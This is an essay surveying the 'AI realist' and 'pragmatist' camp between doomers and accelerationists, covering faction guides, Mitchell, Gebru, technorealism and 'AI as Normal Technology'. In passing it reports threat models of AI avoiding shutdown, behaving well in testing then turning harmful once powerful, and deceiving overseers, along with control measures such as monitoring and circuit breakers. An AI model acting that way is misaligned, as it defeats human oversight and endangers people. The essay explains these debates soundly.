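# AI "realists" and "pragmatists": the middle camp between doomers and accelerationists

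## Who gets placed in the middle

"AI realist" and "AI pragmatist" are labels for people placed between two louder groups in the AI debate: those who fear that artificial intelligence will end humanity and those who want it built as fast as possible. Few of the people in the middle chose either label. Journalists, policy analysts and bloggers have applied them, mostly since 2023, in guides to the debate's factions. The guides differ on who belongs in the middle, with one filling it with critics of the big technology companies and another with the companies themselves.

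A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word is often hostile. Writers on the subject call this danger existential risk, which covers extinction and any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual reasoning is that a system more capable than its makers, pursuing goals they did not intend, might harm people to avoid being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. The Washington Post's guide to the factions, republished by ITPro Today as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), reserves "doomer" for people as certain as Yudkowsky. It lists "AI safety" researchers separately, because they share many of his worries but work on making systems obey their programmers. Most other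 guides put both groups under one name. The worry extends beyond a few enthusiasts. In a 2022 survey cited in the Post's guide, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that humans lose control of AI and perish at 10 percent.

An accelerationist, or booster, thinks AI should be developed as fast as possible and that regulation is the main danger. The usual example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published an essay against the industry's "safety" efforts on 6 June 2023. Axios' *Silicon Valley's contemporary divides* (2023) contrasts his position with that of many of his peers. Andreessen agrees with the doomers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, is possible. He expects it to bring a golden age, and his camp fears that regulators will stifle the technology first, according to the article *Can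 Humanity Survive AI*. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP carried by the broadcaster eNCA, also lists the investor and former White House AI czar David Sacks, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Boosters call the doomers a cult and accuse them of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. There may be few true boosters, though. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that most people who reject the doomers' case are sceptics, who doubt that AI will amount to as much as either camp supposes.

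Arnold and Toner (2024) write in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that for decades only a handful of bloggers, academics and autodidacts took killer AI seriously. The debate became public after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit under the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was too little and that governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In May, Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were developing the technology the statement warned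 about. Outsiders struggled to judge the dispute. When reporters asked President Biden in April whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be."

Guides began to appear within days of the first letter. Reed Albergotti and Louise Matsakis published Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) on 31 March, and the Post's followed in April. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made slides called "AI Worldviews" that July, according to the running list of his work he keeps online (Thierer 2022). On 1 August Adam David Long (2023) posted *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* to LessWrong, a forum where many doomers write. In September the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*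 (2023). AFP's guide appeared three years after the others.

| Author and date | Name given to the middle group | People or firms placed in it | Sorting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti and Matsakis for Semafor, March 2023 | None, beyond a passing "Others want to be cautious" | Nobody by name | The harm each critic fears |
| Washington Post, April 2023, via ITPro Today | None (AI safety, AGI believers, doomers, ethicists) | Nobody | What each faction expects of AI, and who pays for it |
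| Thierer, July 2023 | Realists, of two kinds | See the next section | Worldview |
| Long, August 2023 | Pragmatists or realists | Melanie Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Kate Crawford, Gary Marcus, Klon Kitchen, Michael Lind | What each group worries about most |
| Schneier and Sanders, September 2023 | None (doomsayers, reformers, warriors) | Nobody | The language each faction uses, as a clue to its interests |
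| AFP, September 2026 | "Cautious middle" | OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Attitude to speed and regulation; for the middle, corporate prudence |

### Long's three-sided framework

Long gives the fullest account of a group called realists. He wrote it to explain why the public finds the AI debate harder to follow than the bitter debates over abortion and gun control. He argued that the AI debate has three sides rather than roughly two, so experts who seem to be allies can soon be opposing each other.

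He sorts people by what worries them most. Doomers worry about the end of the world; besides Yudkowsky, he lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Boosters worry about missing out on AI saving the world, and he lists Andreessen, Meta's Yann LeCun, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Palmer Luckey and Emad Mostaque. Realists worry about what powerful humans will do to everyone else with AI. The six realists in his table differ on who those powerful humans are. Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, and Crawford worry about the large technology companies, while Kitchen and Lind worry about America's foreign enemies, China above all. One reader immediately objected that rivalry with China did not belong in the same category as Gebru and Mitchell.

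On each of three issues, by Long's account, two camps unite against the third:

- Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, and that boosters harm society by playing them down.
- Realists and boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now, and that doomers do harm by dwelling on it.
- Boosters and doomers agree that AI is moving very fast and that something like AGI could arrive within a few years, and that realists do harm by refusing to admit it.

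Any yes-or-no question will split three camps two against one unless they all agree, so the alliances by themselves prove little. But all three possible pairings occur. If the camps stood along a line, with doomers at one end, boosters at the other and realists between them, a single dividing point could separate either end from the other two camps, but it could not isolate the realists. On the AGI question, doomers and boosters are on the same side and the realists are alone on the other. Long's realists are therefore at one corner of the triangle he drew for his framework, rather than halfway between the other two camps.

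Long's main example was the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against. Long thought LeCun and Mitchell both made strong cases, but he could not reconcile them. Under his framework, this was because Tegmark and Bengio were both doomers, while their opponents came from different camps. LeCun made a booster's argument that AI is a powerful tool for good and that its problems are technical ones engineers will solve. Mitchell made a realist's argument. She doubted that AI could pose an existential threat in the near term, and thought the risks that mattered were job losses and disinformation.

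The audience's vote could not show which policies the no voters wanted. Someone who voted no might have wanted what LeCun wanted, or much tighter rules on Meta. The LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* records an opening vote of 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against, and Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end.

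LeCun does not fit neatly among the boosters, however. Another of Long's readers pointed out that LeCun had called large language models an off-ramp on the road to AI and had said that nobody had yet built a machine as smart as a cat. LeCun therefore sided with the realists on how soon AGI will come, which leaves the third alliance with only four of the five boosters Long names and makes the Munk team less mixed than Long thought. In response to such criticism, Long conceded that he needed to separate positions from people. He noted that Mitchell had said in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority. When a friend asked Long which group he belonged to, he found that his answer changed from day to day.

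### No middle, or a middle made of companies

Schneier and Sanders also count three factions, but none of them is between the other two. The doomsayers, led by Hinton and Bengio, talk about safety. The reformers talk about ethics or integrity and point to harms that have already happened: racist policing, sexist hiring systems, and badly paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. This group includes Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. The warriors talk about security and competition with China, some from conviction and some for money. Schneier and Sanders argue that the dispute is fundamentally about control and resources. They say they agree with the reformers, but they treat them as a faction like the other two.

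Other writers therefore place half of Long's middle camp on one of the flanks. Long classes Gebru as a realist, Schneier and Sanders class her as a reformer, and the Post's guide lists her as an ethicist. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) works from the manifestos of existential risk proponents, accelerationists and "critical AI scholars", who stress present-day harms rooted in inequality. These three groups are close to Long's triangle without its China hawks, and again none of them is a moderate camp.

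Albergotti and Matsakis instead sorted complaints about AI under five headings: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. A person could worry about all five. The closest their article comes to a middle position may be Albergotti's own opinion at the end. He thinks a ban would fail, as the Luddites did, and wants treaties on autonomous weapons, a better safety net for displaced workers and public money for research on containing AI.

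Other accounts have no middle camp. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), published in The Economist the week OpenAI's board fired Altman, describes doomers and "boomers". Ethan Zuckerman's January 2024 essay for Prospect describes doomers and accelerationists, and urges readers to reject the far-fetched scenarios of both, but doesn't treat those who do as a third camp. In August 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) still described four years of policy as a collision between two narratives. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) instead groups people by how much they use AI and how well they understand it. None of its three groups is a middle camp, including the resisters, who understand AI but want none of it; the other two are power users and doubters.

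AFP's guide mentions a middle group in its opening sentence. The section on that group, "Proceeding with caution", covers four companies and names one person, Altman. AFP presents their stance as typical of large corporations that would rather not be on the wrong side of a political fight. OpenAI under Altman speaks of AI's dangers while accelerating and courting the White House. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long talked about safety while working in Washington to keep regulation to a minimum. The guide places these companies in the middle because of how they behave, whereas it classifies doomers and accelerationists by what they believe about AI. It does not mention Mitchell, Gebru or the rest of Long's realists.

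### Altman moves, Bengio stays

Altman lands in different camps depending on the criteria used. Schneier and Sanders class him as a warrior because he asks for regulation in the name of protection from criminals and terrorists, and because such regulation would cost his smaller competitors more than it would cost OpenAI. AFP puts him at the head of the cautious middle. Long's post did not place him, and a reader complained that it left out an important group of people, such as Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who publicly express fear of existential risk but build advanced AI anyway. Long tentatively replied that there might be two booster positions, one that dismisses the risk, as Andreessen and LeCun do, and one that accepts it and expects to solve it, as Altman does. The same reader thought Altman and Yudkowsky differed mainly on how hard the danger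 is to fix. Because the reader thought they agreed about how dangerous AI is, Altman could also be grouped with the doomers on that criterion.

Bengio is a doomer in all three. Some of the difference could be due to changes at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026. But Long wrote within two months of Schneier and Sanders and still put Altman in a different camp than they did.

The other guides mostly fit this pattern. The Post, Long and AFP all class Yudkowsky as a doomer, and Semafor uses him as its example of the killer-robot school. Long classed Andreessen and LeCun as boosters in 2023, and AFP classed them as accelerationists in 2026. Long puts six people in the middle and AFP puts four firms there, with no names in common.

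Later candidates for the middle vary even more. Long classes Hoffman as a booster, and Schneier and Sanders class him as a warrior. In Hoffman's own scheme of doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers, which Knowledge at Wharton reported in 2025, he is a bloomer, someone who drives forward "while tapping the brakes". He sits on Microsoft's board and led the first investment round in OpenAI's for-profit arm, interests he discloses at length in *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, which argues against pauses and prohibitions. The podcast company Longview's 2025 series on AI has a middle group called scouts, who look for a narrow path between abundance and disaster. The episode on scouts goes back to 2015 and to *Superintelligence*, a book by Bostrom, whom Long lists as a doomer. *The Right Needs AI Realism*, a 2026 opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims the realist label for its own side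 and warns against both boosters and sceptics. The sceptics it describes, who warn of job loss and surveillance, sound very like Long's realists.

Who counts as the middle also depends on which spectrum is used. Edmondson's *AI Spectrum of Views* runs from scepticism to apocalyptic concern, with optimists in between. This puts critics who think AI is mostly hype in the service of corporate power at one end, though they fall in the middle of a spectrum from doomers to boosters.

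The middle looks less stable than the ends, though this is based on a small number of guides. Placement at the ends is not always clear either. AFP counts Amodei among the doomers, while Long was unsure in 2023 where to put the people at Anthropic. Nearly all the difficult cases at the ends are people who run AI companies, who would be hard to place in any scheme that expects people who fear a technology not to build it. The problem in the middle is more general. Doomers must hold a particular belief about extinction, and accelerationists one about speed and regulation, but people have often been placed in the middle just for being neither.

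## What the label says its holders believe

If "realist" or "pragmatist" named a position, you would know roughly how its holder answers four questions: how fast AI is advancing, how seriously to take existential risk, which harms come first, and what the law should do. The answers can vary independently. For example, someone might think extinction very unlikely and still want strict regulation. *VET* (Morris, 2026) similarly sorts public talk about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory (roughly, whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading). None of these dimensions covers the law, where people given the label disagree most.

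### Mitchell and Gebru on present harms

Long put Mitchell and Gebru in the same cluster. Both care more about what AI is doing now than about extinction, but for different reasons.

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Mitchell accepts that AI has made astounding progress but doubts that test scores show what a system can do outside the test. The system may have seen the questions in training, or get the right answers for the wrong reasons. One network for spotting malignant skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph had a ruler in it. Researchers at Apple took a simple sum about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the fruit were smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered like this. Mitchell also argues that a job is more than a set of separate tasks. In 2016 Hinton advised people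 to stop training radiologists, and ten years later there is a shortage of them. The systems in her examples are well behind today's best, so the examples are better evidence about testing than about what AI currently can't do.

Mitchell told the journalist Jessica Nordell that she was not "super worried" about existential risk (Nordell 2025, *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*). Doomers expect a superintelligent system to seek survival and resources whatever its goal. Mitchell thinks this assumes that intelligence means pursuing a goal single-mindedly from outside society. In her view, people are intelligent largely because they share language, tools and one another's knowledge. A doomer could reply that an AI need not be intelligent in the human way to be dangerous. Mitchell does worry about impersonation, disinformation, scams, and biased systems that affect civil rights and privacy.

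She wants more regulation and thinks companies often use competition with China as an excuse to prevent it. This puts her at odds with Kitchen and Lind, the China hawks among Long's realists. She is also suspicious when large companies ask for a ban on open-source models, which threaten their products. In her essay, she adds that the right regulation depends on what AI is. Governments could regulate a tool as they do medical devices or cars, but an agent that might go rogue would call for stronger measures, such as limits on computing power.

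In an interview that the AI Now Institute published in February 2026, Gebru criticised companies for trying to build "one giant model" that does everything. An engineer can check a speech recogniser because its input is constrained and the correct output is known. A chatbot accepts any input and can produce any output, so there is no well-defined task to test it on, and Gebru concludes that it will never be safe. Her example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates. Doctors have used it for patient notes, but it sometimes invents text. In one case it turned a remark about a necklace into an account of a man with a knife killing people. Gebru says that older speech recognition made mistakes but did not invent text.

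Timnit Gebru would rather see small organisations build tools for particular purposes and share their data, as Te Hiku Media in New Zealand does with language tools that help revive Māori. Big companies make this harder. When Meta announced a model that translated 200 languages, 55 of them African, investors told some small African-language firms to close. Her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is building a computing cluster for $400,000, and estimates that the equivalent cloud service would cost almost $2 million a year. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* (July 2026), she calls her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and wants it funded by sources other than companies and the military. The AI Now Institute has made the same argument about power since 2023. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, complained in a 2025 position paper that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable.

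The critics Mitchell and Gebru have similar priorities but different views of the technology. Mitchell uses ChatGPT for translation and AI for help with code, and she expects that people working with AI will advance science, while Gebru asks why anyone needs chatbots.

Neither woman calls herself a realist in these pieces. Mitchell comes closer. She told Nordell that "people in the middle" between accelerationists and doomers say to worry about what AI is doing right now, and she agrees with them. In September 2025 Mitchell published "Magical Thinking on AI", a reply to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* summed up her alternative as "fact-based realism", but this was the reporter's phrase. Gebru would probably reject her place in the middle, because her work with the philosopher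 Émile Torres puts her outside the quarrel. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents that work, which groups doomers and accelerationists in one family of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now.

### The policy moderates

Thierer's 2023 slides divide the realists into "modernizers" and "preservationists". The names suggest that modernizers want to update laws and institutions for AI, while preservationists want to protect what already works. Both would presumably start from existing institutions, which may be why he expects practical governance to come from them. For example, a legislature can amend a liability rule far more easily than it can stop AI research worldwide.

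Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* (2026) gives a fuller version of the moderate case, though without the realist label. Its examples are Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen. They think nobody can predict AI's next few years with any certainty, so anyone who argues from a detailed doom scenario is claiming to know too much. They also think rules written today would depend on similar predictions and would be hard to repeal if those predictions proved wrong. They would therefore let companies release AI step by step and respond to specific harms as they appear, using the courts, standards bodies, disclosure requirements and experiments by individual states. Cosmos separates them from the accelerationists because they accept that AI carries real risks.

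Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them, which doomers doubt. A Quartz newsletter article praising the "boring middle" tries to allow for this. Regulators stress-test banks and cities adopt earthquake codes to prepare for disasters that may never come. The article calls for similar planning for AI, mostly for ordinary harms such as discrimination in hiring but with some attention to unlikely disasters. A city has to adopt its earthquake code before the earthquake, so the article's version of the middle position is more favourable to early rules than Ball and Cowen's.

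Where the moderates stand also depends on who counts as a doomer. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, describes doomers as people who demand extensive testing of AI models before general release. Under this definition, a regulator who demands such testing is a doomer even if they have no opinion on extinction. Frazier argued in May 2026 that the split between accelerationists and doomers in AI policy had collapsed, and that this was overdue.

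### A self-described realist

*An AI Realist Manifesto*, a 2023 LessWrong post, lists ten beliefs that its author offers as a reasonable centre between doomers like Yudkowsky and AI builders like LeCun and Altman. The author agrees with the doomers that AI is dangerous, and that sudden jumps in ability would be especially so, but doesn't expect such jumps. AI researchers think of an idea and then train a system to test it, and as training takes up more of this cycle, replacing the researchers with AI saves less time. If thinking took two fifths of the cycle, removing it entirely would make research only about 1.7 times as fast. The argument assumes that AI could not also shorten the training.

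Slower progress would leave time for what the author calls warning shots, meaning smaller failures that teach people to take AI seriously before it can kill everyone. These might include a company losing everything to an AI trader, or bots making a country's financial system unusable. The author guesses that it would take at most the collapse of one nation to make decision-makers act. A commenter replied that the warnings had already started and people were muddling through regardless, citing a copyright suit over Microsoft's coding tool and a widow who blamed a chatbot for her husband's suicide. The author conceded that convincing everyone might take more deaths than COVID caused, but thought a half-trillion-dollar lawsuit against Microsoft would convince Google's chief executive.

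The manifesto ranks social manipulation, scams and damage to mental health as more likely than new biological weapons or nanotechnology. Its author also thinks existing safety techniques will carry over to AGI, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. A system might never learn everyone's cultural values this way, but the author thinks it could still learn the more important rule against killing people.

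The author would welcome a voluntary slowdown by the labs but wants the government kept out of it. The author thinks the US government is bad at solving problems and that its rivals no longer trust it to keep agreements, and would rather see more lawsuits against AI companies.

Another commenter objected that most people who work full-time on AGI safety are already between the two camps, and named Paul Christiano, Alex Turner and Steve Byrnes. If so, the manifesto's centre includes many people whom most guides would list with the doomers.

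Few others have claimed the name since. The American Conservative's 2026 opinion piece claimed it for the political right. By then, three academics had adopted "pragmatism" and given it a much more developed meaning.

### Sociotechnical pragmatism

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, base their position on the ideas of the American philosophers Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who judged ideas by their practical consequences. They contrast it with two narratives. The first, sociotechnical dogmatism, is the view that technology drives growth and social progress, so restricting it is harmful in the long run. The second, sociotechnical scepticism, is the view that technology tends to worsen existing injustice and can't solve political problems. They stress that these are narratives and not groups of people, and that few people accept a strong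 version of either.

They divide the dogmatic case into four premises, which they take from the philosopher John Danaher:

1. People can establish the relevant facts.
2. There are values by which to judge those facts.
3. Judged by those values, the facts are good on balance.
4. Technology plays a crucial part in keeping them good.

Milder sceptics accept that there are facts and values but deny that technology's benefits outweigh its costs, or that technology determines whether life improves. Crawford, for example, accepts that AI is powerful but counts the exploited workers and environmental damage against it. Strong sceptics deny that there are objective facts or values. Watson and colleagues object that these sceptics can no longer justify preferring one policy to another.

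AI realists and pragmatists take from dogmatism the point that refusing to use AI means giving up benefits, since machine learning helps to find drugs and design safer roads. They also accept the sceptics' evidence of harm, including racial bias in a health-screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans. They then ask what a particular system is for, which values conflict, and what would replace the system, which is often a bureaucracy with its own prejudices.

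One of their two case studies, on fairness in machine learning, opens with a Dutch scandal in which the state wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Watson and colleagues blame SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, but they seem to have confused two systems. The accusations came from the tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, which used a different risk model. A Dutch court halted SyRI in 2020.

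The general problem they describe is real, though. Requiring an algorithm to be fair is too vague, because one survey found 21 definitions of fairness and many of the popular ones conflict. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for every group, while equality of opportunity, as they define it, requires the same approval rate across groups only among people with the same true outcome.

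Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in group A would repay a loan but only 20 in group B. With a perfect predictor, the bank would approve exactly those people. This satisfies equality of opportunity but breaks demographic parity, since the approval rates are 50 and 20 percent. The bank could instead equalize the approval rates by approving the best 35 applicants from each group. It would then turn away 15 people in group A who would have repaid, and lend to 15 in group B who won't. Only 70 percent of group A's reliable borrowers would get loans, compared with all of group B's, and accuracy would fall from 100 to 85 percent. As long as the repayment rates differ, the bank can only satisfy both definitions by ignoring who will repay.

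A dogmatist treats this as an engineering problem and looks for better tools. Strong sceptics think better mathematics will not help, because sorting people into categories is part of the injustice. Watson and colleagues treat it as a choice between competing values. They would rule out any model if another model is more accurate or fairer, and no worse in the other respect, then give the people affected a public say in which of the remaining models to use. This is sensible advice for a bank or a welfare office, but Watson and colleagues accept that it does not determine which model to pick.

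Pragmatism in this sense is also the middle of a different scale, which runs from dogmatism to scepticism. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to slow AI down because it might become too powerful do not fit on this scale, so their scheme offers little guidance on existential risk. They cite books and papers by Crawford and Gebru, whom Long counts as realists, as examples of scepticism, although they also recommend the datasheets Gebru helped devise for documenting training data.

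### Where they agree and where they don't

None of these people makes extinction the first priority. Mitchell and the manifesto's author even list some of the same harms, such as scams and manipulation. Some of them also see a role for courts. Ball and Cowen would rely partly on liability law, the manifesto's author wants more lawsuits, and Mitchell has joined a class action against Meta for using her book without permission.

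The label's holders disagree on whether regulation should grow. Mitchell wants more of it, and Watson and colleagues think self-regulation by AI developers has proved ineffective. Ball and Cowen would wait for specific harms, and the manifesto's author doesn't want the government involved at all. The label "AI realist" alone is therefore not enough to predict a politician's vote on an AI bill.

| Who | How fast is AI advancing? | How serious is existential risk? | Which harms come first? | What should the law do? |
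|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Fast, but tests overstate what it can do | Not a great worry | Disinformation, scams, bias, loss of privacy | Regulate more, whatever China does |
| Gebru | In the wrong direction, towards giant models | Part of an ideology she criticises | Unreliable tools, data theft, exploited labour, corporate power | Her stated priority is funding free of companies and the military |
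| Ball and Cowen | Nobody can predict it | Real risks, but doom scenarios are overconfident | Whatever harms appear in use | Adapt through courts, standards and disclosure |
| *An AI Realist Manifesto* | No very fast takeoff | Serious, but smaller disasters will give warning | Manipulation, scams, damage to mental health | Stay out of any slowdown, except through lawsuits |
| Watson and colleagues | No general answer | Largely outside their scheme | Depends on the system and its use | Regulate in proportion to risk, with audits and transparency |

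## Two worked-out versions: technorealism and AI as normal technology

Writers had already tried to organise a middle camp during the 1990s argument over the internet. Bennahum's *Technorealism* (1998), which twelve people signed, aimed to expand the "fertile middle ground" between techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will fix society's problems, and neo-Luddism, which rejects technology. David Bennahum posted it to a mailing list on 12 March 1998. The other eleven signatories were Brooke Shelby Biggs, Paulina Borsook, Marisa Bowe, Simson Garfinkel, Steven Johnson, Douglas Rushkoff, Andrew Shapiro, David Shenk, Steve Silberman, Mark Stahlman and Stefanie Syman. Nearly all the signatories were journalists or authors. Three worked for Wired or its news site, although Rushkoff (1998), in a column also called *Technorealism*, accused the magazine of pulling internet culture towards big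 business and the laissez-faire right.

They listed eight principles, which in brief are:

1. Technologies are not neutral, because every tool favours some kinds of behaviour over others.
2. The internet is revolutionary but won't bring utopia.
3. Governments have a role online, for example in privacy and technical standards.
4. Information is not the same as knowledge.
5. Putting schools online will not save them, because their problems have little to do with technology.
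6. Legislators should update copyright law for the internet, not scrap it.
7. The public owns the airwaves and should get more in return from the companies that use them.
8. Citizens need to understand technology, since it affects their lives as much as laws do.

Hardly anyone would deny the point that information differs from knowledge, but the points about government, copyright and the airwaves took sides in ongoing disputes. Rushkoff had regarded governments as the enemy in the 1980s, but changed his mind after seeing companies take over wherever the state stayed out.

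Most critics noticed the statement's platitudes. Todd Lappin, an editor at Wired, complained of a "major 'duh' factor", as Gary Chapman reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Treatise of the Plugged In Is Disconnected From Ordinary People* (1998). Johnson replied that the group was deliberately gathering some common wisdom under a new name, so that someone in an argument could say they took a more technorealist position. But the name is little help in a dispute if both sides already share those beliefs, as nearly everyone does. Chapman, who signed the statement, objected that it never mentioned inequality.

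Michael Kinsley, who edited the online magazine Slate, called his attack "Goldilocks in Cyberspace" (dated 21 March in the Berkman Center's press list for its *Conference on Technorealism*). The title presumably mocks people who find every opinion too hot or too cold except the one in between. Rushkoff complained that Kinsley admitted he had not read the statement and had relied on a New York Times report. This makes Kinsley a poor guide to the eight principles, but his joke doesn't depend on their content, because it is about choosing a position for being in the middle.

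About 1,500 people signed, but the movement was falling apart within six months, according to The Village Voice. At least three founders had left the mailing list, which was the group's only organising body, and those who remained had stopped posting. Stahlman thought there had been two movements all along, one to study technology's role in society and one to promote a political platform. Shenk, who had helped conceive the statement, left after falling out with him. Other members had filtered Stahlman's long messages out of their inboxes. Johnson blamed the group's problems on the lack of a plan.

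### Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, worked out a much more detailed position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply a small impact. They describe today's AI as a tool and predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, while transforming the economy over decades. They argue that people should treat it as a tool and keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They reject both utopian and dystopian views for treating AI as something like a new species. In Long's triangle, this puts them at the realists' corner, opposite an alliance of doomers and boosters.

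The prediction depends on separating four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws and changes in how firms are organised. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage.

Safety concerns slow the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that developers don't notice. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor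 had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

Organisations are also slow to adapt. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only when their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Learning from the real world also takes time when mistakes can cause harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed at each stage.

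In their argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Doomers expect power to follow, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its makers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent systems from gaining so much power. They list methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set threshold, and "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision.

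Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that takes over the world's resources because someone told it to make paperclips. If a robot ran red lights or stole to fetch paperclips quickly, people would stop using it long before they gave it a more important task. But a system might behave well during testing and turn harmful once it had enough power. They call this an engineering problem and argue that AI will also help to detect deception. They have less historical evidence for this than for their claims about diffusion, because earlier technologies such as the electric motor could not pretend to be safe.

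"AI as Normal Technology" bases its policy advice on a dilemma. If superintelligence is coming, it is safer for a few closely watched organisations to control powerful AI. If AI is normal, the same policy concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. The paper therefore rejects nonproliferation policies, such as licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing them openly. It favours resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud, and the model writing it has no information about which, so the paper recommends better email filters and security training.

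Many of their proposals would help whether or not superintelligence arrives, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They also want stronger safety nets, and suggest taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts.

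### What could turn out false

The technorealists compared the internet to the car and the telephone, much as Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Each group also claimed to be stating what many people already thought. *Technorealism Get Real*, a 1998 defence of the movement, appealed to a "silent majority", and Narayanan and Kapoor believe some version of their worldview is widely held. Both groups also faced the "duh" complaint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that many readers found their thesis almost tautological, but replied that it needed stating because the superintelligence worldview dominates the discussion.

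The two versions sometimes differ in emphasis. The technorealists' first principle was about biases built into tools, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor usually look for harm in how people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also give inequality the prominence that Chapman wanted.

The larger difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that could be proven wrong. Besides slow economic change, they predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly in high-stakes work. They also predicted that it would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The human forecasters are allowed to work in teams and use simple automated tools, so an AI that beat one unaided expert would not disprove the forecasting prediction.

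The core of the thesis is harder to refute, because evidence about AI's capabilities can't settle it alone. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor described it as a view of how technology affects society, in which benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, nor should a disappointing model make anyone more confident in it.

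### The abnormal technology reply

The strongest reply came from the AI Futures Project. Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

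They also argued that a few users, above all the AI companies, matter far more than the rest. These companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If AI automates their research, it will produce better AI, which will speed up the research again. The resulting systems could then help remove the obstacles to using AI elsewhere. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the AI Futures Project concluded that the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and saw no reason for this to continue.

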